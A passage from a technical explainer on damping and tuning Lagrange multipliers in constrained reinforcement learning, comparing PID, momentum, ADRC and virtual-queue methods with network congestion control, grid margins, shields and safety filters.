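The first correction is the running total used in dual ascent, which keeps raising p until the queue returns to its target. The second raises p while the queue grows and lowers it while the queue shrinks. In the paper's example, a was 0.00001822 and b was 0.00001816, so one packet of growth since the last sample raised p about 300 times as much as one packet of standing excess over the target.

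They chose the gains (the multiplying constants a and b) for the fewest senders and the longest round trip expected on the link, because the queue is most sensitive under those conditions. In simulations, the queue stayed near its target of 200 packets as the load changed, while RED's queue settled at a different length for each load. However, gains chosen for the worst case make the controller sluggish the rest of the time.

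### Gains that follow the load

PIE (Proportional Integral controller Enhanced), which the IETF published in 2017, reduces that sluggishness. It measures how long packets wait instead of how many are queued, because 200 packets mean a long wait on a slow link and almost none on a fast one. The target wait is 15 milliseconds. Every 15 milliseconds, the router adds two corrections to the drop probability, one for the current excess delay and one for the change in delay since the last update.

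PIE also scales both gains with the drop probability p. It uses them in full when p is above 10%, halves them below 10%, and divides them by 8 below 1% and by 32 below 0.1%. When loss is rare, each sender has many packets in flight and halves that number after a loss, so a small rise in p removes a lot of traffic. The router can therefore use p, the current price, to gauge how sensitive the senders are without counting them.

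In a comparison Comcast published in 2021, cable modems with PIE had upload delays of about 15 to 30 milliseconds under load, while a nearly identical model without PIE averaged about 250 milliseconds.

CoDel (Controlled Delay), which Kathleen Nichols and Van Jacobson introduced in 2012, drops packets on a schedule instead of at random. It tracks the shortest wait of any packet over the last 100 milliseconds. This minimum stays high only when the queue never empties, so brief bursts don't trigger drops. If it stays above 5 milliseconds, the router drops a packet, then drops more at shrinking intervals of 100/√n milliseconds, where n is the number of drops so far, until the delay falls. The square root matches TCP's response to loss, so throughput declines roughly linearly. In simulations, the same settings worked as the link's speed changed.

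The newest design, DualPI2, is a coupled controller for L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss and Scalable throughput), in which senders make a small correction for every marked packet instead of halving their rate after a loss. DualPI2 keeps L4S and ordinary traffic in separate queues and computes one internal value p′ with a PI rule. It drops or marks ordinary packets with probability p′² and marks L4S packets with probability at least 2p′. At p′ = 10%, these probabilities are 1% and 20%, which give the two kinds of sender similar rates. Squaring p′ cancels most of the change in TCP's sensitivity, so the gains can stay constant, whereas PIE needs its table. In the designers' tests, L4S packets typically queued for less than a millisecond.

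The cable standard DOCSIS 3.1 requires modems to support a version of PIE, and many Linux systems use a CoDel variant that gives each flow its own queue by default. L4S is at an earlier stage of deployment. Comcast began offering it to some home customers in January 2025, with support from Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Valve, and Linux added DualPI2 in kernel version 6.17 later that year. Users benefit only if both the congested link and the application support L4S.

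### The PID multiplier, line by line

Plain dual ascent has the running total but no correction for growth or decline. Stooke and colleagues added one, along with a third term, to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. At each update, for average cost C and limit d, their method computes

Δ = C − d

∂ = max(0, C − previous C)

I = max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

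The first line is the current excess. The second is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell, so this term opposes increases without slowing decreases. The third is the running total. The last line weights the three by separate gains. With K_P and K_D at zero, the update is plain dual ascent with a step size of K_I.

The proportional term adds friction to the spring equation. In the one-variable problem, the multiplier now changes at a rate of α·(x − 1) + β·x′, where β is the proportional gain, and the motion becomes

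x″ + (a + β)·x′ + α·(x − 1) = 0

With a = 1 and α = 4, the first overshoot was 44%. Setting β = 3 removes it. In a problem with many variables, the extra friction acts only along the direction in which the constraint changes, and Stooke and colleagues show that it is never negative. A squared penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian, adds the same friction plus a second term that can be negative.

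The example agent that closes a tenth of its gap at each update shows the effect. K_I is 0.01 throughout:

| K_P | Fewest contacts after first reaching the limit | Summed positive violation | Highest multiplier | Updates until cost stays within 2.5 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 313 | 2.2 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 22.1 | 132 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 0.075 | 24.3 | 109 | 3.4 | 6 |

The multiplier peaks higher with the proportional term, but it peaks at the first update, when the agent is 40 contacts over its limit. Without the term, it peaks at the ninth update, when the agent is within four contacts of its limit and no longer needs a high multiplier.

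A proportional term alone cannot hold the agent at its limit. With K_P = 0.075 and no running total, this agent would settle at 35 contacts, because the price would stay positive only while contacts exceeded the limit. RED has the same fault, since it needs a persistent queue to keep its price positive.

#### How large the proportional gain should be

Let s be the drop in contacts per unit of λ and T the response time in updates. For an agent that responds gradually, the swings disappear when

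s × K_P ≥ 2√(s × K_I × T) − 1

For the example agent, the two-copy experiment that measures the loop gain gives s = 40 and T = 10, so K_P ≥ 0.075.

A larger proportional gain, K_P, is not always safer. If the agent adapted fully before each update, every correction at K_P = 0.075 would be three times too large, and the contacts would swing more and more widely. That agent would need K_P below 0.02. Real policies usually adapt slowly, which favours a substantial K_P, but a pure delay in the measurement favours a smaller one.

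Noise also limits the gain. If the batch average has a standard error of 7 contacts, K_P = 0.075 randomly shifts the multiplier by about 0.5 at every update, when its correct value is 1. The running total alone would shift it by 0.07. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional term with an exponential moving average that kept 95% of its old value at each update.

Such smoothing delays the signal by about 19 updates, which is harmless only if the cycles are much longer than that. The example agent's cycle lasts 32 updates. With 95% smoothing and K_P = 0.075, its swings shrink to 20% of their size with each cycle, about the same as with no proportional term. A designer who copies the published smoothing and gains together may get no damping from the gains.

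### Results by gain setting

In the Safety Gym experiments, Stooke and colleagues compared K_P values of 0, 0.25 and 1, each over a wide range of K_I, and averaged four runs per setting. On DoggoGoal2, both positive values reduced most of the oscillations to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to a K_I of about 0.1. On DoggoButton1, plain dual ascent with K_I = 0.01 oscillated at all four limits from 50 to 200, and K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at every limit.

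The summed positive violation fell in all four tasks for K_I below 0.1. At higher values, the running total dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On DoggoGoal2, the PI runs also combined high return with low violation in ways that plain dual ascent did not match at any step size. This is the stronger result, since a method can reduce violations just by giving up reward.

The steadier multiplier seems to explain why reward did not drop. On DoggoButton1, a fast running total made the multiplier swing between its extremes, so the policy learned about reward at some updates and almost only about safety at others. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly level and the policy could improve its reward at every update.

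On DoggoButton1, the derivative term removed cost overshoot from both plain and PI runs and slowed the rise in cost towards the limit. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With derivative control, the cost rose to the new limit more gradually and overshot less. In the one-variable spring, this term makes the mass heavier instead of adding friction, so it resists sudden changes but does not stop a swing already under way. It is also the term most sensitive to noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed it and measured the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

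The right gains still depended on the scale of the rewards, so Stooke and colleagues also tried multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to its own. A multiplier of 1 then gives reward and safety equal influence on the policy. On PointGoal1, with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001, training ran almost identically with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their usual size. DualPI2 squares its signal for the same reason. Both methods change how much effect a unit of price has, so that one set of gains fits more situations.

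All these gains were tuned by hand, and later users still have to tune them. *TCRL* (2026), which trains agents to withstand tampering with their observations, adopts the PID rule because it overshoots less, but notes that the three gains need fine-tuning.

### Why momentum makes the swings worse

Neural networks are usually trained with momentum, which keeps part of each previous step and adds it to the next. It is tempting to update the multiplier the same way. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, showed why this backfires. Their rule, νPI, changes the multiplier by

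κᵢ × e + κₚ × (ξ − previous ξ)

before the usual floor at zero. Here e is the current excess, ξ is its moving average, and ν is the share of the old average that each update keeps. With ν = 0 there is no smoothing, and the rule compares the current excess directly with the last one.

Without smoothing, the multiplier rises faster than under dual ascent when the violation is growing and more slowly when it is shrinking. It can even fall while the agent is still over its limit. With κᵢ = 0.01 and κₚ = 0.05, it falls whenever the excess has shrunk by more than a sixth since the last update.

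Sohrabi and colleagues proved that momentum is a special case of νPI with a negative κₚ. With a step size of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, κₚ is −0.9. When κₚ is negative, the update raises the multiplier more if the violation is shrinking and less if it is growing, which reduces damping.

They tested the rules on three tasks, none of which involved an agent. The first was a small classification problem whose correct multipliers are known. They tuned every method by grid search, but only νPI found the correct multipliers. Gradient ascent, Adam, and positive and negative momentum failed.

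In the second, an image classifier had to use no more than 30% of the connections in each of several layers. Dual ascent overshot, leaving the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. With κₚ = 8, νPI kept every layer between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it. Test accuracy was 86.2% with νPI and 84.1% with dual ascent, because the νPI network kept more of the connections it was allowed. Raising κₚ steadily reduced the overshoot until the network ended slightly above its limit. Sohrabi and colleagues therefore suggest searching for κₚ by repeatedly halving an interval, or fixing a large κₚ and trying several values of κᵢ around a good dual ascent step size.

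The third task required a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates to ten groups of people. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified noise and made training unstable, even though each multiplier changed only once per pass through the data, based on the exact violation over the whole training set. With ν = 0.99, νPI reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for dual ascent. Both ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%, so dual ascent already handled the constraint adequately. An agent's constraint estimates are far noisier than these, and the fairness result is the best guide to what would happen in agent training.

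Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, focus on noise that accumulates in the running total. Their method stores a multiplier u but trains on max(0, u + ρ × excess), then moves u a fraction η of the way towards that value. While the limit binds, this is a PI rule with a proportional gain of ρ and an integral gain of ηρ, and batch noise still enters the total. Once the limit stops binding, the stored multiplier decays to zero and stays there, whereas under dual ascent a chance run of high readings can push it up again. Their abstract reports steadier multipliers and smaller violations on optimisation, allocation and ranking tasks. Again, none of the tasks involved agents.

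### Predicting the cost, or cancelling what disturbs it

A PID rule uses only past costs. Predictive Lagrangian optimisation, from a 2025 paper on constrained reinforcement learning, instead sets the multiplier by model-predictive control, which simulates several steps ahead, chooses the best sequence of inputs, applies the first and then plans again. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization methods for solving Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2025) describes the purpose as "to anticipate constraint violations and adjust dual variables proactively". The multiplier is the input, and the model predicts how gradient steps will change the policy. The paper on constrained reinforcement learning reported a feasible region (the states from which the agent can keep to its constraints) up to 7.2% larger than with a PID multiplier, at a similar reward. This gain is small given that the method needs a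 usable forecast of its own training.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, from January 2026, instead uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything that moves the cost, apart from the multiplier, as one unknown disturbance. A small running calculation called an observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier includes a term to cancel it. The resulting rule is a PID controller whose gains all depend on the observer's speed ω, which adapts during training to estimates of how abruptly the cost has been changing.

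#### A limit that tightens gradually

The controller also replaces the limit d with a moving target r(t), which starts at the agent's initial cost and settles at d without oscillating. If the initial cost is C₀ and is not yet changing,

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d) × (1 + ct) × e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. For the example agent, with c = 0.1 per update, the target is 65 at the start, 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 29 after 40. The multiplier no longer builds up a large total early on because it is chasing a target that the agent can nearly meet.

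An agent that followed this schedule exactly would have a summed violation of about 800, far more than any row in the PID table. The schedule suits training in a simulator, where early contacts are harmless, but is a poor choice on a physical robot. For an agent that starts below its limit, such as a legged robot that cannot yet walk, the same formula gives a target that starts low and rises.

#### What the reported cuts mean

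The paper reports reductions of up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These are best cases. With PPO on four tasks that the paper uses to summarise its results, the share of training episodes over the limit of 25 fell by between 33% and 60% compared with the PID rule:

| Task | Plain dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
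| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

Each figure averages five seeds, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points.

This measure favours cautious agents, because an agent whose average cost equals the limit exceeds it in roughly half its episodes. On a simulated hopping robot trained with TRPO, another standard algorithm, ADRC cut violations from 39% with PID to 0.9%. But the PID agent's average cost was already within the limit at 24.4, and ADRC lowered it to 12.0 while reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. So part of the improvement came from leaving half the allowance unused. On a simulated swimmer, however, TRPO with ADRC had fewer violations and earned more reward.

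The gains over PID were smaller with the off-policy algorithms DDPG and TD3, and on RacecarButton both algorithms violated the constraint least under plain dual ascent. Some reporting is also inconsistent. The DDPG and TD3 results for CarPush in the main text reappear under CarGoal in the appendix, with the plain and PID labels swapped. ADRC with PPO exceeded the limit in 50% of CarButton episodes in the main comparison but in 94% in the ablation test.

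That test supports both parts of the method on RacecarGoal, where removing either the moving target or the adaptive ω raised PPO's violation rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%. On CarButton, removing the moving target made no difference with PPO but nearly tripled violations with TRPO.

Other settings still matter, although the paper argues that its automatic choice of ω ends the trial and error of PID tuning. On CarPush with PPO, the violation rate was 16% at c = 0.1, 57% at 0.15 and 12% at 0.2, which looks more like variation between runs than a real effect of c. Raising one feedback gain from 0.1 to 1 increased the rate to 86%, worse than PID's 67%. The estimates used to choose ω are also fragile, because they divide changes in the cost's acceleration by changes in the cost, and two nearly equal cost readings can make the result enormous.

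Strong added noise also hurt performance on the swimmer, reducing ADRC's training reward from 35.7 to 12.4 and raising its violation rate from 11% to 24%. The paper includes no test of the PID rule under the same noise, so it is unclear which method works better under noise.

### A comparison that found no best rule

Spoor and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion from 2,480 training runs. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two limits each, they compared plain dual ascent, a PID rule and the best fixed multiplier from their earlier sweep. No method was consistently best, and the ranking often changed between a task's two limits.

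Most of those runs mapped the trade-off between reward and cost. The sweep of fixed multipliers took 2,000 runs, and the tests of the best fixed value took another 160. The remaining 320 went to the two automatic rules, with ten seeds for each rule at each limit. Judged by average cost over the last 5% of training, plain dual ascent met the limit in 12 of 16 cases, while the PID rule and the fixed multiplier each met it in nine. In three of its four misses, dual ascent exceeded the limit by less than two contacts.

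This seems to contradict Stooke and colleagues, but the gains were very different:

| Study | K_P | K_I | K_D | Step size of plain dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | 0.25 and 1 in the main tests | Varied over several orders of magnitude | 0 in the main tests | Same range as K_I |
| ADRC paper, PID baseline | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.035 |

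The proportional gain in the newer study was 2,500 to 10,000 times smaller than in the original. Stooke and colleagues also list a cost scaling of 1/10. If that scaling applied to the controller's input, the effective ratio was 250 to 1,000. Spoor and colleagues balanced the reward and cost gradients in every run, but the original paper did not do so in its main tests, so a unit of λ was not quite equivalent in the two studies. Neither factor explains a difference of several hundred times. At K_P = 0.0001, an excess of 40 contacts adds 0.004 to the multiplier, which is too little to have any damping effect.

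The running total was slow too, because its gain was 350 times smaller than the step size listed for plain dual ascent. On the goal task with a limit of 10, the best fixed multiplier was 4.67. The PID multiplier started at 1, and each run lasted 1,750 epochs. Assuming one update per epoch, it could reach 4.67 only if the agent averaged 21 contacts over the limit for the entire run. The PID agents ended at 27.5 contacts, which is consistent with a multiplier that was still climbing. They earned 22.3 in reward, compared with 6.6 for dual ascent, because they had not yet learned to respect the limit.

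The two studies also measured different things. Stooke and colleagues added up violations over all of training, where damping should help most. Spoor and colleagues compared results near the end, when a well-tuned dual ascent may have settled even without damping. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that using a single PID setting is a limitation, though they describe that setting as the most common in practice. If so, many published PID baselines may have had almost no damping.

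Their study is therefore only weak evidence against PI control, but it is good evidence that designers shouldn't rely on the PI label or the default gains. It also gives a reason to test more than one limit, because the trade-off curves change slope and a single set of gains can be too slow at one limit and too fast at another. A router running PIE handles this by looking up its gains in a table. A designer with a sweep of fixed multipliers could build a similar table from the slope of cost against λ, using smaller gains where the cost falls steeply, though none of these studies tested this.

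### Verdicts

| Remedy | Verdict for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price proportional to the excess alone, as in RED | Not transferable | It leaves the agent permanently over its limit |
| Gains calculated for the worst case | Supported only by argument | The agent studies tuned gains by hand or used a single setting |
| Gains read from a table, as in PIE | Supported only by argument | A sweep of fixed multipliers could supply the table |
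| CoDel's minimum delay | Not transferable | It detects a queue that never empties, whereas the agent's limit applies to an average |
| DualPI2's squared signal | Not transferable | It relies on TCP's known response to loss |
| Balancing reward and cost gradients | Tested in agents | It made training almost independent of reward scale |
| Proportional term | Tested in agents | It reduced violations on four tasks, with gains far above some common settings |
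| Derivative term | Tested in agents | It reduced overshoot but needs heavy smoothing |
| Residual-controlled multiplier | Supported only by argument | The tests covered optimisation, allocation and ranking |
| Predictive Lagrangian optimisation | Tested in agents | It improved slightly on PID and needs a model of how the policy will change |
| Disturbance rejection with a moving limit | Tested in agents | It usually reduced violations, in some cases by leaving much of the allowance unused |

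## Keeping a margin and a hard stop

Even a well-damped price changes only after a measurement, so traffic or hazard contacts can exceed the limit before the price takes effect. Network and grid operators therefore also aim to stay below the physical limit, and they install equipment that cuts off traffic or power in an emergency, regardless of the current price.

Multiplying a margin by the shadow price gives a quick estimate of how much reward the margin gives up. The example agent's shadow price is 1, so training it to a limit of 22 instead of 25 should reduce its reward by about 3 units. The exact reduction is 3.1.

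### A queue that fills early

Kunniyur and Srikant (2004), in *An Adaptive Virtual Queue (AVQ) Algorithm for Active Queue Management*, built a margin into the congestion price. The router keeps a virtual queue, a number in its memory that tracks how long its queue would be if the link were slightly slower. When the virtual queue overflows, the router marks the arriving packet, and senders slow down before a long real queue builds up.

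If the virtual link has a fixed speed, the size of the margin depends on how many senders there are. In simulations, an earlier scheme of this kind left as much as a quarter of the link idle. Kunniyur and Srikant therefore adjust the virtual capacity continuously:

change in virtual capacity = a × (target share × real capacity − arrival rate)

When traffic exceeds the target, the virtual capacity shrinks and the router marks more packets. This works like dual ascent with a limit slightly below the real capacity. On the example link of capacity 10, a target share of 98% gives a limit of 9.8. The price settles at 0.204 instead of 0.2, and the senders' total benefit falls by 0.04.

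With the same 98% target, a simulated link carrying 180 long transfers and a stream of short ones ran at 98.3% of capacity. Its queue usually stayed below 20 packets, and it lost only 10 of roughly 250,000 packets. The PI controller used the whole link but had longer queues and lost more packets. When Kunniyur and Srikant raised their target to 100%, bursts of short transfers could overflow the buffer.

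### Backlog as a multiplier

Michael Neely's drift-plus-penalty method, which engineers use to schedule wireless networks, turns a limit on an average into a virtual queue. In each time slot the controller chooses an action with reward r and cost c, and the average cost must not exceed d. The cost enters the queue, and d leaves it:

new Q = max(0, Q + c − d)

Like the multiplier in dual ascent, the queue is a running total of past excess over the limit, so if the queue stays bounded, the long-run average cost meets the limit.

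To keep the queue short, the method tracks Q²/2. In one slot this grows by at most Q × (c − d) + B, where B is the largest possible value of (c − d)²/2. The controller weighs this growth against reward, using a constant V, and picks the action with the highest

V × r − Q × c

*A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (2015) gives the same rule for minimising a penalty. Dividing by V turns the expression into r − (Q/V) × c, which is reward minus a price times cost. The multiplier is therefore λ = Q/V, and dividing the queue's update by V gives

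new λ = max(0, λ + (1/V) × (c − d))

This is dual ascent with a step size of 1/V.

The same quantities show that doubling V halves the bound on lost reward and roughly doubles the queue. Let r* be the best average reward within the limit, and suppose that conditions vary independently from slot to slot. Some rule, possibly a randomised one, earns r* at an average cost of at most d. The controller's choice scores at least as well as that rule's, so on average V × r − Q × (c − d) is at least V × r*. The expected growth of Q²/2 is then at most B − V × (r* − r). Because Q²/2 starts at zero and cannot become negative, the average loss of reward is at most B/V. The queue, however, has to reach about V times the shadow price.

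The example agent's step size of 0.01 means V is 100. The 100 units of excess from its earlier runs are the backlog that sets its price.

In a network, the queue often consists of real packets. *Achieving Utility-Delay-Reliability Tradeoff in Stochastic Network Optimization with Finite Buffers* (2015) uses Little's law (the average wait equals the average queue length divided by the arrival rate) to show that delay grows in proportion to V, and notes that the standard method assumes unlimited buffers. *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs* (2014) applies the rule to a transmitter, which then sends only when its backlog times the channel's current rate is at least V. A larger V saves power by making the transmitter wait for better conditions. In general, getting within about ε of the lowest average power requires a queue proportional to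 1/ε and a convergence time proportional to 1/ε².

### Surviving the loss of one element

Grid operators choose their margins to withstand particular failures. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one line, transformer or power plant. Suppose two parallel lines of 100 MW each connect the distant $20 plant to the town that needs 150 MW. Together they could carry all of it for $3,000 an hour, but if one line failed, the other would be overloaded. The operator therefore sends only 100 MW over the pair and buys 50 MW from the local $50 plant, which raises the bill to $4,500. The margin costs $1,500 an hour, or 50 MW times the $30 price difference.

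Operators also pay some plants to hold reserves, spare output that they can deliver within minutes. The reserves can usually replace the largest single source of power. Many markets choose reserves and energy in the same calculation, so reserves have their own shadow price.

An N-1 test for an agent would disable each sensor or motor in turn and require the average cost to stay within the limit every time. Each failure would add a constraint with its own multiplier. However, one policy would have to work in several versions of the environment, so the proof that the duality gap is zero would no longer apply.

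### Tightening an agent's limit

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, brought the virtual queue to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, learns one table of expected future reward and another of the constrained quantity, and keeps a virtual queue Z. Rewritten for a cost that must stay under a limit, it picks the action with the highest

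expected reward − (Z/η) × expected cost

so the multiplier is Z/η. (Here η is a scaling constant, not the step size.) The tables take the place of the immediate r and c in Neely's rule, because an agent's action also affects later steps.

Triple-Q aims for d − ε instead of d:

new Z = max(0, Z + estimated average cost − (d − ε))

In a run of K episodes, this update happens once every K^0.6 episodes, or about 250 times in a run of one million. The margin ε shrinks in proportion to 1/K^0.2.

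Wei and colleagues assumed that some policy meets the limit with slack δ, though their algorithm can run without the value of δ. They proved that over K episodes the total reward lost grows no faster than K^0.8, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the total violation is zero once K is large enough. With ten times as many episodes, the bound on reward lost per episode falls by 37%. Earlier algorithms that learn a model of the environment had a better bound on lost reward, proportional to √K, but their bound on violation also grew as √K.

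The margin itself can account for the K^0.8. An agent can meet the tighter limit by using the policy with slack for a fraction ε/δ of its episodes. It therefore loses at most that fraction of the highest possible reward, and the loss over K episodes grows as K × K^−0.2 = K^0.8.

The total violation is a signed sum, like Müller and colleagues' weak regret, so it can be zero even when some episodes violate the constraint. The theorem also requires the number of episodes, K, to be large enough that the margin takes up at most half of the slack. By the paper's formula, a task with five states, five actions, five steps and a slack of 1 would need more than 10⁵¹ episodes, so a designer cannot use the theorem to choose a margin for a real run.

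In the same year, Tao Liu and colleagues proved a stronger result, that an agent can avoid violations throughout learning, with high probability, while its lost reward grows only as √K. But the designer must first supply a policy known to meet the limit with a margin.

A practical way to set the margin can be to use the uncertainty of the final test. In the earlier example, the standard error over 400 test episodes was 1.25 contacts. Training to a limit of 22.5 contacts leaves a margin of two standard errors below 25 and lowers the example agent's reward by 2.6 units. Single episodes can still go far over 25.

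### Hard stops in networks and grids

Networks and power grids both have hard stops that don't depend on anyone responding to a price. A router with a full buffer drops every further packet, whatever the congestion price. On a power line, a protective relay monitors current and voltage and can open a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second of a fault.

Slower problems leave the operator time to give orders. In manual redispatch, the operator tells particular plants to raise or lower their output, outside the market's calculation. If that is not enough, the operator sheds load, cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system. During a winter storm on 15 February 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid fell from its normal 60 hertz to about 59.3. The grid's operator, ERCOT, ordered load shedding that reached 20,000 MW.

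Hard stops can also spread a problem. In the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, relays disconnected overloaded lines that had no fault, which shifted power to other lines and overloaded them too. Margins are valuable partly because they make such emergency action rare.

### Blocking an agent's actions

Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres from a hazard, must stay at least 0.2 metres away, and chooses a new speed every 0.2 seconds. Its highest safe speed towards the hazard is 0.5 metres per second. Projection lowers a proposed speed of 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves a proposed speed of 0.4 unchanged.

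A robot that brakes slowly needs a safety check that looks more than one step ahead. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a filter that plans several steps ahead with a model of a drone's motion. It changes the proposed action as little as possible while ensuring that the drone can still reach a state known to be safe. In simulation, their filter and two related changes cut the share of training steps that broke a constraint from 83% to 0.2%, but each step took about five times as long.

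Shields usually start from explicit safety rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, whereas a post-posed shield lets the agent choose and overrides unsafe choices.

Some shields only reduce the chance of an unsafe action. One method multiplies the probability of each action by its probability of being safe, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. For example, a policy might drive forward 80% of the time and turn 20% of the time. If driving forward has a 50% chance of being safe and turning is certain to be safe, the shielded policy still drives forward 67% of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. A neural network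 learns the probability that each manoeuvre will finish safely.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields often need a model of the environment, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor. Lagrangian training needs only a measurement of the cost, so it works on tasks where nobody can write a shield.

### Limiting each policy update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, applies the limit to training updates instead of single actions. At each update, it looks for the small change in policy that most improves the predicted reward while satisfying

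current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d

Like a grid operator's solver, CPO computes a new multiplier each time instead of accumulating one. Its calculation also estimates how cost would change with the policy, which a calculation for a frozen policy leaves out. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so CPO keeps each update within a trust region around the current policy. Errors in the estimate can still take the agent over its limit, and nothing in CPO stops a dangerous action during an episode.

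### Comparisons with Lagrangian training

*CSPO* includes a comparison of CPO, a newer trust-region method called C-TRPO, and PPO with plain dual ascent. All had a cost limit of 25. On four navigation tasks, the average cost near the end of training was as follows, with reward in brackets:

| Task | Plain dual ascent | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 25.8 (0.5) | 33.3 (0.9) | 34.8 (0.7) |
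| CarGoal | 26.8 (27.7) | 27.4 (26.7) | 28.3 (23.1) |
| PointButton | 24.1 (9.1) | 25.0 (7.0) | 28.9 (6.5) |
| PointGoal | 22.0 (21.8) | 26.9 (22.6) | 24.8 (19.3) |

Plain dual ascent had the lowest cost on every task. C-TRPO did better on five locomotion tasks, where it always stayed within the limit, while dual ascent exceeded it twice by small amounts.

A different comparison, in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), favours CPO on safety. On PointGoal1, CPO's average cost was 26, compared with 90 for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, but CPO's reward was slightly negative. The Lagrangian agent is a weak baseline because it was far over its limit, possibly because its multiplier had not had time to rise.

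Shields have reduced violations more. Ascari and colleagues tested theirs on simulated city maps, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians or, on the larger map, entering a military zone. Their Lagrangian baseline chose from the same manoeuvres as the shielded agent. When the safety network was trained alongside the policy, the shielded agent had 83% fewer violations than the baseline on the larger map and 80% fewer on the smaller one. With a safety network trained in advance, it had 99% fewer on the smaller map. All of these agents learned to reach the goal.

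On the smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, so it could slide into a pedestrian after trying to stop. A shield that checked only the next move could not account for this, and the longer-range shield cut violations by a further 75% to 98%. But Ascari and colleagues assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. The Lagrangian agent had no such rules and had to learn from its violations, so the comparison partly measures the value of the extra information.

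Other shields show the same pattern, sometimes with lower reward. *ProSh* (2025) reports that its shield kept costs under the limit on several simulated robot tasks where CPO and Lagrangian methods often exceeded it, but CPO earned more reward on one of them. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) prevented all violations once its model of the environment was accurate. In some environments, CPO and Lagrangian PPO often earned more reward, but they had violations.

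*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce long-run reward compared with the best policy that never fails. Such a filter changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety. The result requires the filter to stay on after training.

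In tests on a simulated car, a stricter filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a safe stop. The fallback policy plays much the same role as a grid's reserves. This filter allowed no violations during training on two tasks, and the final return matched or exceeded that of CPO and of ordinary training. The tests did not include a Lagrangian method. The guarantee depends on a stopped car being safe, and an aircraft has no equivalent state.

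### How a shield can switch off the price

A designer who adds a shield to Lagrangian training may disable the multiplier without noticing. Suppose the example agent has learned to make 25 contacts per episode at λ = 1, and the designer adds a shield that blocks all of them. The measured cost drops to zero, which is 25 below the limit. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.25 per update and reaches zero after four updates. The agent then attempts 65 contacts per episode, and only the shield prevents them.

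An imperfect shield can have the same effect. If it blocks a share p of attempted contacts, the measured number of contacts per episode at λ = 0 is 65 × (1 − p), which is below 25 when p is above 62%. With a shield that blocks 90%, the agent has 6.5 measured contacts per episode and a multiplier of zero. It looks very safe, but it would make 65 contacts per episode if the shield failed.

The Texas market had a similar fault in February 2021. The price calculation did not count customers without power as unmet demand, so wholesale prices at times fell to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour while millions of people were cut off. State regulators ordered ERCOT, the grid operator, to count that demand, which raised prices to the $9,000 cap.

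Packet drops don't have this problem, because senders slow down when they detect a lost packet. When the adaptive virtual queue drops packets instead of marking them, it counts only the packets it admits, but the senders still detect the dropped ones. An agent, by contrast, learns nothing from a blocked action unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

#### Agents that depend on their filters

Two experiments have measured this dependence, though with fixed penalties for blocked actions instead of a multiplier. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a highest possible return of 250. They subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward:

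| Penalty α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

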